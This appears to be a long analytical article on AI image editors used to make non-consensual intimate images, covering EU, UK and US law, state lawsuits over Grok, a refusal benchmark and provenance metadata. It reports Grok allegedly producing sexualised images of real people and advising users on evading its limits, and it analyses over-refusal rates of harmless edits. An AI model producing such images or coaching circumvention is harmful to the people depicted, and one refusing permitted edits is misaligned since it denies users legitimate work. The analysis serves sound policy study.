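Someone can edit an intimate photograph without breaking the ban. Under the new Article 5(1b), an edit doesn't count as manipulation if it neither exposes more of any intimate parts nor changes the nature of any sexual activity shown. Recital 12's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading and raising the contrast or brightness. The ban therefore doesn't cover a man brightening a nude photograph of his former girlfriend, though sharing the photograph may well be a crime. It does cover him using the software to remove the rest of her clothes from a photograph that shows her topless.

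Under recital 12, intimate parts include the genitals, pubic area and anus, exposed buttocks, and exposed female breasts, nipples or areolae. The picture must also be realistic, meaning that it shows the person's face, voice or body credibly. The scene can be absurd, and the body doesn't have to match the person's real one. Yukari complained that the body in the pictures was not even hers, but a provider could not use that as a defence. The ban doesn't cover cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, or realistic pictures of partly nude people that reveal no intimate parts.

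That last exclusion determines whether the ban applies to most swimwear edits. If a stranger edits the photograph of the woman at the bus stop to put her in a one-piece swimsuit, the result shows no intimate parts or sexual activity, so the ban doesn't apply, even if she objects. The ban probably covers a thong seen from behind, because it leaves the buttocks exposed. It also covers a transparent bikini, such as the one Grok produced for CBS, if the breasts show through. Editing a photograph to put a colleague in lingerie is outside the ban as long as the fabric covers the intimate parts.

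A large share of the pictures in the January flood showed people in bikinis and underwear, so the ban does not cover many of the images that helped prompt it. It may still limit such pictures indirectly, since a company worried about producing nudity by mistake has reason to block requests that come close. The regulation also leaves in place national remedies protecting a person's image, privacy and dignity, which could apply to some swimwear edits.

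Other abusive edits are even further from what the law forbids. Removing Al-Khatahtbeh's hijab exposes her hair, which isn't an intimate part, and putting a teenager in a Nazi uniform covers more of her body than her own clothes did. A nudified picture with the head cropped off may also fall outside the law if nobody can identify the woman, although on Benn's account it is still a picture of her.

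Drawing the line at anatomy has a practical advantage because software can check whether a finished picture shows bare breasts, but not whether the subject would find it degrading. Under the EU rule, companies have to consider consent, which can't be determined from the picture, only if the picture crosses that anatomical line.

### Objections to the EU ban

In June 2026, a month before the regulation passed, the civil-liberties network European Digital Rights (EDRi) criticised both the ban and the way legislators had added it. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), EDRi's joint position with Amnesty International, ARTICLE 19, Access Now and others, accepts that the abuse is real and severe. But it urges the European Parliament to reject the whole package, most of which delays or loosens other parts of the AI Act.

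EDRi objects to how the ban was added, because the AI Act already had a procedure for this. Article 112 lets the Commission propose changes to the list of prohibited practices every year, which leaves time to consult the people affected. Legislators instead put the ban into a bill meant to simplify existing rules, and EDRi fears that the prominent ban made a deregulatory package look protective. The regulation's recitals cite an urgent need for an explicit prohibition. Negotiators agreed on the text on 7 May, about four months after the flood of images on X, and the ordinary route would probably have taken longer. But the ban's undefined terms suggest that the haste did some harm to the drafting.

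EDRi argues that the concepts of intimacy and sexual content are too broad and could affect sex workers, sexual-health information and security research. It also thinks the emphasis on body parts and identifiability misses the real issue, consent. The legislators answer in recital 14 that the ban covers only realistic pictures of identifiable people, exempts anything the person agreed to and applies only when the system increases nudity or explicitness. Providers of ordinary systems have to take reasonable measures, not guarantee a result. These limits answer the charge of breadth well, and EDRi's point about consent seems unfair because the rule depends on explicit consent.

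The reply is a weaker answer to EDRi's warning about over-filtering. Refusing every request for a nude costs the operator of a general-purpose editor much less than verifying consent. Many companies will therefore refuse, and adults with a lawful use for intimate editing will have to find other tools.

EDRi also objects to making companies liable simply because outsiders can jailbreak a system, or get around its restrictions with specially worded prompts. The final text partly meets this objection, since a provider with adequate safeguards isn't liable for every successful jailbreak. But safeguards are adequate only if they anticipate foreseeable circumvention, so a provider can't ignore a jailbreak that users are sharing publicly.

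### Offences in England and Wales

English law focuses first on the person making the request. Since January 2024, it has been a crime to share an intimate picture of someone without their consent, even if the picture only appears to show them. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made it an offence, from February 2026, to create such a picture of an adult or ask for one. These offences apply even if nobody else sees the picture, so they cover the philosophers' example of a deepfake kept secret and the private user whom the EU ban leaves out. Someone who types a request for such a picture under a stranger's photograph may commit the requesting offence.

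The English definition of an intimate picture is also wider than the EU's. It includes genitals, buttocks or breasts covered only by underwear, so editing a colleague's photo to show them in lingerie can be a crime in England, even though the EU ban wouldn't cover the software used. Swimwear is less certain, because a bikini isn't underwear, though it covers about as much.

The UK government announced in December 2025 that it would also ban nudification tools. The next month the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said that the Crime and Policing Bill would make it an offence to supply tools designed to create non-consensual intimate images. That offence would cover a dedicated nudifier, but it would be harder to use against a general-purpose editor, whose developer can point to many other uses. The EU's second case for providers goes further in this respect. How the UK offence applies to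 a supplier depends on its final wording and start date.

### The US Take It Down Act

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, applies to real intimate pictures and to "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate picture of an identifiable person that someone made with software, including by altering an authentic photograph, and that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from a real one. A picture is intimate under the Act if it shows sexually explicit conduct or uncovered genitals, pubic area, anus or female nipples, but not if it shows only uncovered buttocks.

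The EU rule depends on whether the body looks credible, but the US definition covers a picture only if a viewer could not distinguish the whole of it from an authentic one. A nudified photograph with a large "AI" label across it might therefore fall outside the US definition, even though the label does little to reduce the harm to the woman it shows.

Applied to an adult who hasn't consented, the two definitions lead to these results:

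| Edit | EU ban on systems | US removal duty, once someone posts the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Coat replaced by an ordinary swimsuit | Outside | Outside |
| Coat replaced by a thong that bares the buttocks | Probably inside | Outside |
| Clothes removed, realistic result | Inside | Inside |
| Clothes removed, cartoon result | Outside | Outside |
| Private nude photograph brightened | Outside | Inside |
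| Hijab removed, other clothes kept | Outside | Outside |

The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such pictures, with extra conditions for pictures of adults, or to threaten to publish them. It also requires platforms to remove them on request, a rule that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has enforced since 19 May 2026. Social networks, messaging services and picture-sharing sites must offer a clear way to request removal (FTC, 2026). After receiving a valid request, a platform has 48 hours to remove the picture and any identical copies it knows of. Each violation can cost up to $53,088.

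Shortly before the deadline, the FTC's chairman wrote to 15 companies, including X, Meta and Alphabet, to remind them of the duty. The agency also opened a website where people can report platforms that ignore a valid request or have no process for making one (FTC, 2026).

A removal deadline is an improvement for people like Maddie, whose reports X never answered. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) reports that almost 30% of the sexualised images of children that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found on X were still there a week or more after it flagged them, and many that X had removed remained accessible at separate web addresses.

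Removing a fake after it is posted still protects people much less than preventing the edit. Suppose a fake of the woman at the bus stop goes up on Monday, and a friend tells her about it on Tuesday morning. Even if she files a request at once, the platform can lawfully leave the picture up until Thursday morning. By then her colleagues may have seen it and strangers may have saved it. If someone runs the same edit again, the duty to remove identical copies won't cover the second fake, because it won't match the first. She also can't file a request unless she knows the picture exists, and if someone makes it in a private app and shares it by email, there may be no covered platform to ask. The removal duty doesn't require the company that runs the editor to change the tool.

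Free-expression groups worry instead that platforms will remove too much. Before the bill passed, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and others objected that 48 hours is too short to check whether a complaint is genuine. They also objected that the Act has none of the safeguards in US copyright law, which lets users contest the removal of their posts and penalises people who knowingly file false claims. A politician could try to use the procedure against satire, or an activist against a rival's lawful posts.

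The incentives support this objection. If the FTC pursues every case, a platform that keeps a picture despite a 1% chance that the request is valid faces an expected penalty of about $531 (1% of $53,088). The Act protects the platform from liability for removing lawful material in good faith, so deleting the picture carries almost no legal risk. Supporters can reply that the definition is narrow, that each request needs a signature and a good-faith statement that the person depicted did not consent, and that a wrongly deleted picture is much easier to restore than a reputation. These are good reasons for a fast deadline, but they don't explain why the Act gives the person who posted the picture no way to appeal, since an appeal after the removal wouldn't delay it.

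### Virginia and Oregon against the makers of Grok

On 23 November 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued the companies behind Grok in their state courts. The defendants are SpaceX, X Corp. and two companies named SpaceX Super Intelligence, formerly xAI. Baltimore had brought a similar case in March, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), which asks for civil penalties and an injunction under a city consumer-protection ordinance.

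The states also rely on consumer-protection law, so their cases concern what the companies told the public as well as what the editor did. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) compares the two complaints. In both, the states accuse the companies of misleading people about Grok's safeguards. Oregon also alleges that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, a claim much closer to the EU's second case.

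The Virginia complaint relies partly on the developer's instructions to Grok. According to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026), an Associated Press report, the complaint alleges that the instructions told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" don't necessarily mean someone is underage. It also alleges that X simply made abuse profitable by limiting image editing to paying users. It calls X's January promises about edits of real people false or misleading, because users could still make such pictures in the separate app and on the website. The state also alleges that users openly traded jailbreaks and that the companies were slow to respond.

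Oregon's complaint is more about missing precautions. Silverman (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* that the state alleges Grok lacked protections standard in the industry, including adequate testing before release, filters on prompts and outputs, and independent evaluation. The Oregon Department of Justice's announcement of the suit, *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), quotes Attorney General Dan Rayfield as saying that the companies treated the lack of safety measures as "a feature, not a bug".

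Oregon cites a rise in the two companies' reports of suspected child exploitation to the national hotline, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, as evidence of weak safeguards. But a company also files more reports when it starts looking harder, and X hosts a lot of material unrelated to Grok. The allegation that fewer than 13,500 of xAI's more than 135,000 reports were initially actionable is more damaging, because better detection wouldn't explain why the rest lacked information that investigators needed.

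In the statement Silverman quotes, the company blames users. It calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent and says that such content and nonconsensual explicit images of real people have no place on X or in Grok. It says people who made such images deliberately broke its terms and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". It also says it promptly tightened protections, now uses classifiers to screen every prompt and output, and reports offenders to the police. The company has also filed at least three federal lawsuits against users.

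Some users did work around the filters, but the people who asked for a bikini in plain words in early January did not, and neither did the Reuters reporters who told Grok that the subject hadn't consented. The company's description of its current classifiers doesn't address the claim about what it had in place last December. How Grok behaves now is less clear. The states allege that it can still make such images and advises users on getting around its limits, but Popular AI notes that Virginia's own investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the suit. The courts haven't yet ruled on any of these allegations.

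A likely defence is Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from most liability for what their users post. In October 2025 the same Richmond court held that Section 230 didn't bar Virginia's claims against TikTok under the same consumer-protection statute, and let the suit proceed, according to the Virginia Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Miyares' Suit Against TikTok Moves Forward*. That ruling doesn't bind another judge, but the states' position here looks stronger in one respect, because Grok made the pictures itself and often posted them from its own account, whereas TikTok mostly shows videos that its users made.

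Virginia asks for up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, and Oregon law allows up to $25,000. The totals depend on what counts as one violation, and Oregon wants each misleading statement, omission or unconscionable tactic to count separately. If a court found 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $25 million in Virginia and $250 million in Oregon. Both states also want the companies to give up profits from any violations.

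The injunctions that both states seek could matter more than the money to people whose photographs are on X, because a court can order changes to the editor itself. Both attorneys general had joined a coalition of 35 that wrote to xAI on 23 January (North Carolina Department of Justice, *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition*, 2026). The coalition demanded, among other things, that every X user be able to decide whether Grok may edit their content (D.C. Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*). An order to that effect would cover swimsuit and hijab edits as well as nudes, but only for pictures that people post themselves.

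## When editing systems refuse

A hosted editing system can prevent an abusive edit by refusing the request before it makes the picture. To refuse the right requests, it has to consider the photograph and the instruction together. "Remove the shirt" is an ordinary request if the photograph shows a washing line, but an abusive one if it shows a colleague. Text-to-image generation is easier to filter in this respect because the text contains the whole request.

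Separate filters for text and images can't block some harmful edits without also blocking harmless ones. Suppose a system blocks a request if either filter rejects it. Users upload a photograph of a shirt on a washing line or one of a colleague outdoors, and type either "remove the shirt" or "make the sky bluer". Of the four combinations, only removing the colleague's shirt should be refused. To block it, either the text filter must reject "remove the shirt", which also blocks the edit to the washing line, or the image filter must reject photographs of the colleague, which also blocks making the sky bluer.

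### A grid of images and instructions

Yang and colleagues, who compared the hosted and local versions of Qwen's editor, built a benchmark called EditSafetyBench around this problem. It sorts images into safe and unsafe, where an unsafe image already shows something like violence or nudity. It sorts instructions by whether they are neutral, reduce the risk or ask for something harmful. A sensible system would respond roughly like this:

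| | Neutral instruction | Risk-reducing instruction | Harmful instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe image | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| Unsafe image | Disputed | Allow | Refuse |

People disagree about whether an editing system should refuse a request such as brightening a violent photograph. The violence is already in the picture, so the edit may add no harm, but improving the quality of a sexual or hateful picture can help whoever wants to spread it. Yang and colleagues count a refusal here in the system's favour, but accept that the right answer depends on where the company offers the editor and on its policy.

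The images come from UnsafeBench, an existing collection with labels for 11 categories of risk, such as hate, violence, sexual content, political content and spam. The researchers scored the collection with OpenAI's moderation tool, then picked the safe images with the lowest scores and the unsafe images with the highest. They took 30 safe and 30 unsafe images from each category, half made by people and half by AI, for a total of 660.

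Every image got the same nine instructions. The three neutral ones were to improve the quality, adjust the brightness and contrast, and crop the picture. The three risk-reducing ones were to make the picture safer for a general audience, obscure harmful content, and blur private and identifying details. The three harmful ones were to make unsafe content prominent, add unsafe elements, and make unsafe content persuasive (the paper withholds their exact wording). Because the wording never varied, any difference in refusals between safe and unsafe images must come from the pictures.

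The 5,940 pairs went to four systems: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT Image, and the hosted and local versions of Qwen. A request counts as blocked if the system refused it or kept returning an error. The local Qwen model blocked nothing. These are the percentages that the other three blocked, worked out from the paper's figures for allowed requests:

| Image | Instruction | Gemini | GPT Image | Hosted Qwen |
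|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6 | 6.8 | 1.5 |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9 | 81.5 | 2.1 |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2 | 22.4 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2 | 20.5 | 11.0 |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3 | 81.7 | 12.3 |

Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT Image blocked 81.6%, with almost no difference between safe and unsafe images. When the instruction was neutral, they blocked only 24.2% and 22.4% of edits to unsafe images. OpenAI's moderation tool rated these neutral requests as riskier on average (0.195) than harmful instructions on safe images (0.113), yet Gemini and GPT Image blocked the harmful instructions more than three times as often. Yang and colleagues conclude that the systems' refusals depend much more on the text than on the image.

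The low refusal rates for neutral edits are less worrying than they look. The political category covers pictures of politicians, ballot boxes and protests, and the public-health category covers pictures of people who are ill. Many people have good reason to brighten such pictures, and a system that refused to do so would be a nuisance.

Both systems blocked neutral and risk-reducing edits to unsafe images at similar rates, which is a better sign of trouble. Gemini blocked 24.2% of the neutral edits and 20.2% of the risk-reducing ones, and the gap for GPT Image was only two percentage points. If the systems had judged the image and instruction together, they should have been far more willing to blur a violent scene than to sharpen it, but they behaved more like separate filters for each.

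Small differences in wording also affected refusals. GPT Image refused every request to add unsafe elements but allowed a third of the requests to make unsafe content prominent, although the moderation tool gave the two instructions the same score. Yang and colleagues suspect that the word "inappropriate" in the first instruction triggered the refusals. The system may instead be stricter about adding harmful content than about drawing attention to what is already there, which would be reasonable.

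### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means blocking a request that is harmless. The benchmark's score for it pools three rows of the results: neutral edits to safe images, risk-reducing edits to safe images, and risk-reducing edits to unsafe images. Each row has 330 images and three instructions, so 990 requests, and the score is the plain average of the three. For Gemini it is

$$\frac{10.6 + 11.2 + 20.2}{3} = 14.0\%.$$

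Gemini blocked about 105, 111 and 200 requests, or 416 out of 2,970 (14%). Nearly half of these over-refusals were of requests to make an unsafe picture safer. GPT Image blocked 11.5%, and well over half of its over-refusals were of this kind. Someone who wants to blur a victim's face in a violent photograph before showing it to others could expect a refusal about one time in five.

Because most people edit more ordinary pictures, Yang and colleagues also ran the nine instructions on 200 everyday photographs from MagicBrush, another collection. Over-refusal was 3.6% for Gemini and 0.7% for GPT Image, compared with 10.9% and 7.0% on the benchmark's safe images. Yang and colleagues instead compare the new rates with the 14.0% and 11.5% above, which overstates the drop because those figures include unsafe images. A harmless picture that touches on a sensitive subject is much more likely to be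 refused than an everyday one, and some protective perturbations are designed to trigger such refusals.

### Sexual images and the Qwen service

The systems reacted most strongly to sexual images. The paper's results by category combine all nine instructions, so a system that refused exactly the three harmful ones would allow 66.7% of requests. On safe images in the sexual category, Gemini allowed 65.2% and GPT Image allowed 60.4%. On unsafe sexual images, they allowed 24.4% and 14.8%, so they also refused most of the neutral and risk-reducing edits.

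No such reaction appeared for hateful images, where GPT Image allowed slightly more edits to unsafe pictures (68.1%) than to safe ones (65.9%). For unsafe political images, GPT Image allowed 70.4% of requests and Gemini allowed 34.8%. Yang and colleagues attribute the result for sexual images to more than a decade of work on software that detects nudity. Whether a symbol is hateful depends much more on context.

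A nudity detector can recognise an intimate photograph when someone uploads it, but this is less useful against nudification, which starts from a photograph of a clothed person that looks safe. The system then has to recognise the request from the instruction, or block the nude picture before it reaches the user.

The hosted Qwen service had the opposite weakness to Gemini and GPT Image. On unsafe images, it blocked 12.0% of neutral instructions and 12.3% of harmful ones, so the instruction hardly mattered. Harmful instructions with ordinary photographs nearly always got through. These figures fit an image filter better than the basic text filtering Yang and colleagues describe. The service blocked 61.9% of requests involving unsafe sexual images (about 167 of 270), and that group of 30 pictures accounted for roughly two-fifths of everything it blocked.

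### What the benchmark leaves out

EditSafetyBench scores whether a system allows or refuses an instruction, not the picture it produces. This matters most when a harmful instruction comes with a safe image. GPT Image allowed 31.5% of the harmful instructions on the everyday photographs, but some of those edits may have produced nothing harmful. If someone asks an editor to make the unsafe content in a picture of a fruit bowl more prominent, there is no unsafe content to change, and the user may simply get the fruit bowl back.

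The researchers also tested models that are no longer the newest, gemini-2.5-flash-image (the original Nano Banana) and gpt-image-1-mini (a small version of an early OpenAI model). OpenAI released GPT Image 2.5 on 8 September 2026, according to PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI's New Image Model on Real Photos*, and has since released Images 2.6. *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google's image app moved to Nano Banana 2.1 in November. The researchers also used the models through developer interfaces, and the same model may refuse different requests inside a consumer app.

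OpenAI has also changed its filters. Its September system card describes a joint check of photograph and instruction that was not in its April card. Yang and colleagues call for this kind of check, but nobody has published results for OpenAI's check on their grid.

The grid's most important omission, for photographs of real people, is consent. The photograph of the woman at the bus stop would count as a safe image, and brightening it would count as a neutral edit, whoever asked. The grid has no category for a realistic, non-sexual change that she would object to, such as putting her at a demonstration. Better pictures wouldn't fix this, because consent isn't visible in the picture or the instruction. A benchmark could at least include instructions in which the user admits that the subject has not agreed, as the Reuters reporters did with Grok.

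Yang and colleagues also used plainly worded instructions. People who try to get around an editor's refusals often succeed, so even a high refusal rate mainly measures protection against casual misuse.

### What the companies' rules forbid

The companies' written rules cover consent and forbid more than the law does. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban non-consensual intimate content and the use of someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A realistic picture of a woman without her hijab would probably break the likeness rule, although the EU ban doesn't cover it, while an obvious cartoon of a friend would be allowed under that rule.

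OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (July 2025) went further, telling users not to edit images of any real individual without that person's explicit consent. Taken literally, this forbids turning a stranger's coat blue or removing a passer-by from a wedding photograph. OpenAI can't enforce such a rule when the request arrives, so the rule is more useful as grounds for closing an account after someone complains.

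xAI, now called SpaceXSI, has the most explicit wording on nudification. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, bans undressing real people or otherwise altering their likeness to show them in an intimate or sexual context. It also bans deceptive impersonation and portraying someone in a false light, which could cover the fake demonstration. X's January restrictions on the @Grok account had been stricter for editing than for generation.

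Google's rules are spread over several pages. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans content that facilitates non-consensual intimate imagery. A help page on enforcement, Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, lists using someone's image without their consent among the violations the company looks for. People can also fill in a form to report that another user of the Gemini app generated or altered their likeness without explicit consent. Google doesn't accept removal requests through that form, so anyone who wants the picture taken down has to fill in a different form.

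**Children.** All three companies ban the sexual exploitation of children. For its March 2025 launch, OpenAI also barred users from editing uploaded photographs of children, though they could generate photorealistic children from text within its other rules (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). OpenAI promised to consider later whether it could safely allow such edits. The system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 mention extra monitoring around minors but neither repeat nor lift the ban.

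To apply the ban, OpenAI needed a classifier that could tell photographs of children from photographs of adults. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97% of the photorealistic children, missing about 33 of 1,113, but only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults, missing about 206 of 919. OpenAI had tuned the classifier to label doubtful cases as children, and warned that the mistakes might include younger-looking adults.

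In ordinary use this could affect more adults than children. Suppose that 1,000 people upload portraits, 100 of them of children, and that whenever the classifier fails to recognise an adult, it labels them a child. It would correctly stop 97 edits to portraits of children and wrongly stop about 200 to portraits of adults. Real portraits may be easier to judge than OpenAI's test set, which would mean fewer mistakes. Many people would accept these mistakes for a rule about children.

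**Public figures.** OpenAI used to try to stop its DALL·E models from depicting any public figure. In March 2025 it began to allow adult public figures, with the same safeguards it applied to edits of uploaded photographs of people. It still tried to block photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, and it let public figures opt out of being depicted. The software doesn't always follow the written policy, though, and ChatGPT refused when Kramer and colleagues asked for celebrities by name.

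The current OpenAI and SpaceXSI policies have no separate rule for public figures. They give politicians the same protection against deceptive pictures as anyone else, and OpenAI also bans impersonation and election interference. Google DeepMind's documentation for its image models doesn't single out public figures either. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists general policies against harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit content.

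### What the companies publish about their refusals

None of the companies' system cards and model cards described here includes a separate result for edits of real people. OpenAI comes closest because it publishes how often its filters fail. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote 3,112 prompts designed to produce forbidden images. An automated grader found that 685 of the resulting images broke the rules. The filter that checks prompts would have caught 529 of these, and the filter that checks images would have caught 598. Together they would have caught 658 and missed 27.

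OpenAI reports this as 99.1% safe output, which is correct but flattering because it includes the 2,427 prompts for which the model made an acceptable picture anyway. Of the images that broke the rules, the filters missed 3.9%. Checking the finished picture caught 129 images that the prompt filter had missed. This check should be especially valuable for editing, where the text instruction may reveal little about the result.

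In the newer Images 2.5 card, OpenAI reports that 0.52% of its test prompts for sexual content led to a forbidden picture that the user would have seen, compared with 2.07% for Images 2.0. These percentages are consistent with a test of about 193 prompts, which would mean the number of such pictures fell from four to one, and OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. OpenAI gives no separate rate for compromising pictures of real people. It includes them in an "other" category with religious satire and jailbreak attempts, where the rate was 1.64%.

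These newer cards no longer report over-refusal, but the 2025 addendum did. On test conversations written by outside experts, the image filters alone let through unsafe output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of the time. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests, unsafe output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. On prompts meant to resemble everyday use, wrongful refusals were below 1% either way. Those prompts were text only, so they don't measure how often people editing family photographs were wrongly refused.

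Google publishes a lot about how well its models edit, but its model cards for Flash-Lite Image and Flash Image give no safety results for edited pictures. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026) compares the model with other companies' models on ten kinds of editing, including editing pictures with up to five characters. The Flash Image card refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* for more on safety, but the evaluations there, such as "Image to Text Safety", concern written answers. Both image cards describe red-teaming by specialists, so Google may well test how its editors handle photographs of real people, but outsiders can't see the results. xAI had not shown even the Canadian regulator how well its safeguards worked.

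### Refusing every edit of a real person

If a system can't tell who has consented, the simplest safe policy is to refuse to edit any photograph that shows a person. This would have stopped the flood of edits on X, and users couldn't get around it by lying about consent. But it would also make the editor useless for much of what people want, since more than half of the requests in the large Reddit collection concerned people, their bodies or their clothes.

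The rates for everyday photographs in EditSafetyBench allow a rough comparison, using a hypothetical million requests to edit pictures of people, of which 10,000 are harmful. That share is invented because no company publishes the real one.

| Policy | Harmful edits blocked | Harmless edits blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Filter as strict as GPT Image's | 6,850 | 6,930 |
| Filter as strict as Gemini's | 8,880 | 35,640 |
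| Refuse every edit of a person | 10,000 | 990,000 |

Moving from Gemini's filter to a total ban would stop another 1,120 harmful edits and block about 954,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 850 for each harmful edit prevented. The true ratio is probably lower, because real abusers' requests aren't always worded as openly as the benchmark's. If the filter caught only half of the harmful edits, the ratio would be about 190 to one.

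Neither ratio is enough to decide whether a total ban is justified. A woman whose colleagues pass round a fake nude of her loses far more than a user who can't recolour a coat, so someone could reasonably accept 850 refused coats to prevent that harm. The better argument against a total ban is that a narrower one would give most of the same protection. Refusing only sexual or undressing edits of anyone who looks real would prevent the worst pictures and rarely affect someone restoring a grandfather's portrait. The narrower ban wouldn't cover deceptive edits with no sexual content or insults such as removing a hijab, so a company would still have to rely on less certain checks for those.

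A total ban would also fail to stop some abuse. The software has to recognise that a photograph shows a person, and OpenAI's 2025 classifier missed about 1% of photorealistic people in its test. Determined abusers could switch to running an open-weight model at home. Many casual abusers probably wouldn't, judging by how much the abuse on X grew once it took only a short public reply.

OpenAI has tried something close to a ban in video. When it launched Sora 2, it restricted uploads of images that showed a photorealistic person, according to the *Sora 2* system card. It later relaxed the rule to let users make videos from photographs of family and friends after attesting that the people in them had consented, according to *Creating with Sora safely*. An attestation doesn't prove consent, but it makes the user stop and think, and it gives the company a clear reason to act against someone who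 lied.

OpenAI's view of still images had already moved in this direction. Willison (2025) quotes Jang, who led work on model behaviour at the company, as describing a shift away from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" towards preventing real-world harm. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, an essay on OpenAI's March 2025 launch, Jang argued that people tend to overlook the harm of doing nothing, including the good uses that never happen because a company feared the worst case. That point is fair, but a looser editor mostly benefits its users, while its mistakes may harm people who have never used it. A company that listens mainly to its customers will therefore tend to hear only from those who benefit.

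A company can also withhold a particular kind of edit from everyone. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* notes that the model can change what people say in a video, and that Google is restricting this ability while it works out how to offer it responsibly. People who want to dub their own videos lose a useful tool but can still use the model for other edits.

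## What editing does to the record of a photograph's origin

Suppose the editor accepts the request and returns the photograph of the woman at the bus stop with her coat changed to blue. Someone who later sees the picture may ask whether it is real or AI-generated. Either answer would mislead them, because the woman did stand at that bus stop but the editor changed her coat. The picture mixes what the camera recorded with what the editor generated, and the two can't be cleanly separated because the decoder redrew her face and the street along with the coat.

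An edited photograph needs a record of which photograph it came from, what changed and who changed it, but editing tends to destroy whatever record the original already had. A picture generated from text needs little more than a record that a model made it.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials are signed metadata that list an image's source and edits. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. The metadata sits in a block called a manifest. If the camera and the editor both support the standard, the record of the blue coat builds up like this:

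1. The camera writes a manifest stating that it captured the image. The manifest includes a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes that comes out differently if even one byte changes. The camera then signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature, but nobody can forge it without the key.
2. The uploader gives the photograph to the editor, which makes the blue-coat picture. This is a new file, so it needs a manifest of its own.
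3. The editor lists the uploaded photograph in the new manifest as an ingredient, and marks it as the parent, meaning the file from which the new one derives. The camera's manifest comes along with it, and the editor can add a thumbnail of the original.
4. The editor records its actions, in this case that it opened the parent and edited it. It can also give a source type from a standard list. A picture made entirely by a model is "trained algorithmic media", while one that mixes a model's output with other material is a "composite with trained algorithmic media". The blue-coat picture belongs in the composite category.
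5. The editor computes a hash of the new file and signs the manifest with its own key.

A viewer with the right software can then see much more than a yes-or-no label would show: that a camera took the original, that a named company's editor changed it, and, if the thumbnail is there, that the coat used to be red.

The signatures prove who vouched for each step and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that the picture is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a computer screen, even if the screen shows a fake image. The list of actions can also be vague, since "edited" could mean a new coat or a new face. And if the model narrowed the woman's jaw without being asked, the list won't include that change, because the editing software has a record of the user's request but not of what else the model changed.

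The thumbnail makes up for much of this, because a viewer can compare the original with the edited picture. But someone who edits a photograph to hide a child's face or a street sign doesn't want the original attached to the result. The standard lets them omit such details, and the people with the most to hide will delete the whole manifest.

### Where the chain breaks

The manifest often disappears without anyone deleting it on purpose. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026) explains that C2PA ties the manifest to the exact bytes of the file, so the tie breaks when those bytes change.

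Suppose the uploader posts the blue-coat picture on a social network. The site shrinks and recompresses it, and may discard the manifest. If the site kept the old manifest, its hash would no longer match the file, and checking software would report that the file had changed. The site could avoid this by signing a new manifest that lists the upload as an ingredient. If a reader then takes a screenshot, the phone makes a new file from the pixels on the screen. That file contains no record of the original photograph or its edits, so nobody could tell from its metadata that the picture ever had one.

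The record of origin can also be lost before the edit, because an abuser usually finds the photograph on a social network, where it may already have lost its manifest. If it has, the editing tool will sign a valid manifest that lists a picture of unknown origin as its ingredient. That manifest will describe the edit accurately even if the picture was itself a fake. An open-weight model running on the user's own computer adds no manifest unless the user installs software that does.

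C2PA's remedy for a lost manifest is a soft binding, an identifier in the picture itself that lets software look up the manifest. It can be a watermark that carries a key, or a fingerprint that software computes from the picture and compares with a registry. Kazempourradi and his co-authors, who work for a provenance company, tested openly available methods of both kinds. On one set of altered images, at least one of the two methods recovered the link to the manifest for 69% of the copies.

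False matches are the other difficulty. Kazempourradi and colleagues argue that a service with millions of images needs a false-match rate of one in ten million comparisons or lower. Even at that rate, a search through ten million registered images would return one wrong picture on average. The best fingerprints recognised up to 75.5% of transformed images at this false-match rate, and the best one licensed for commercial use recognised 65.0%. The two kinds of binding can also interfere with each other. Adding a watermark changed one standard fingerprint, ISCC, so much that 62.0% of images no longer matched their own earlier entries.

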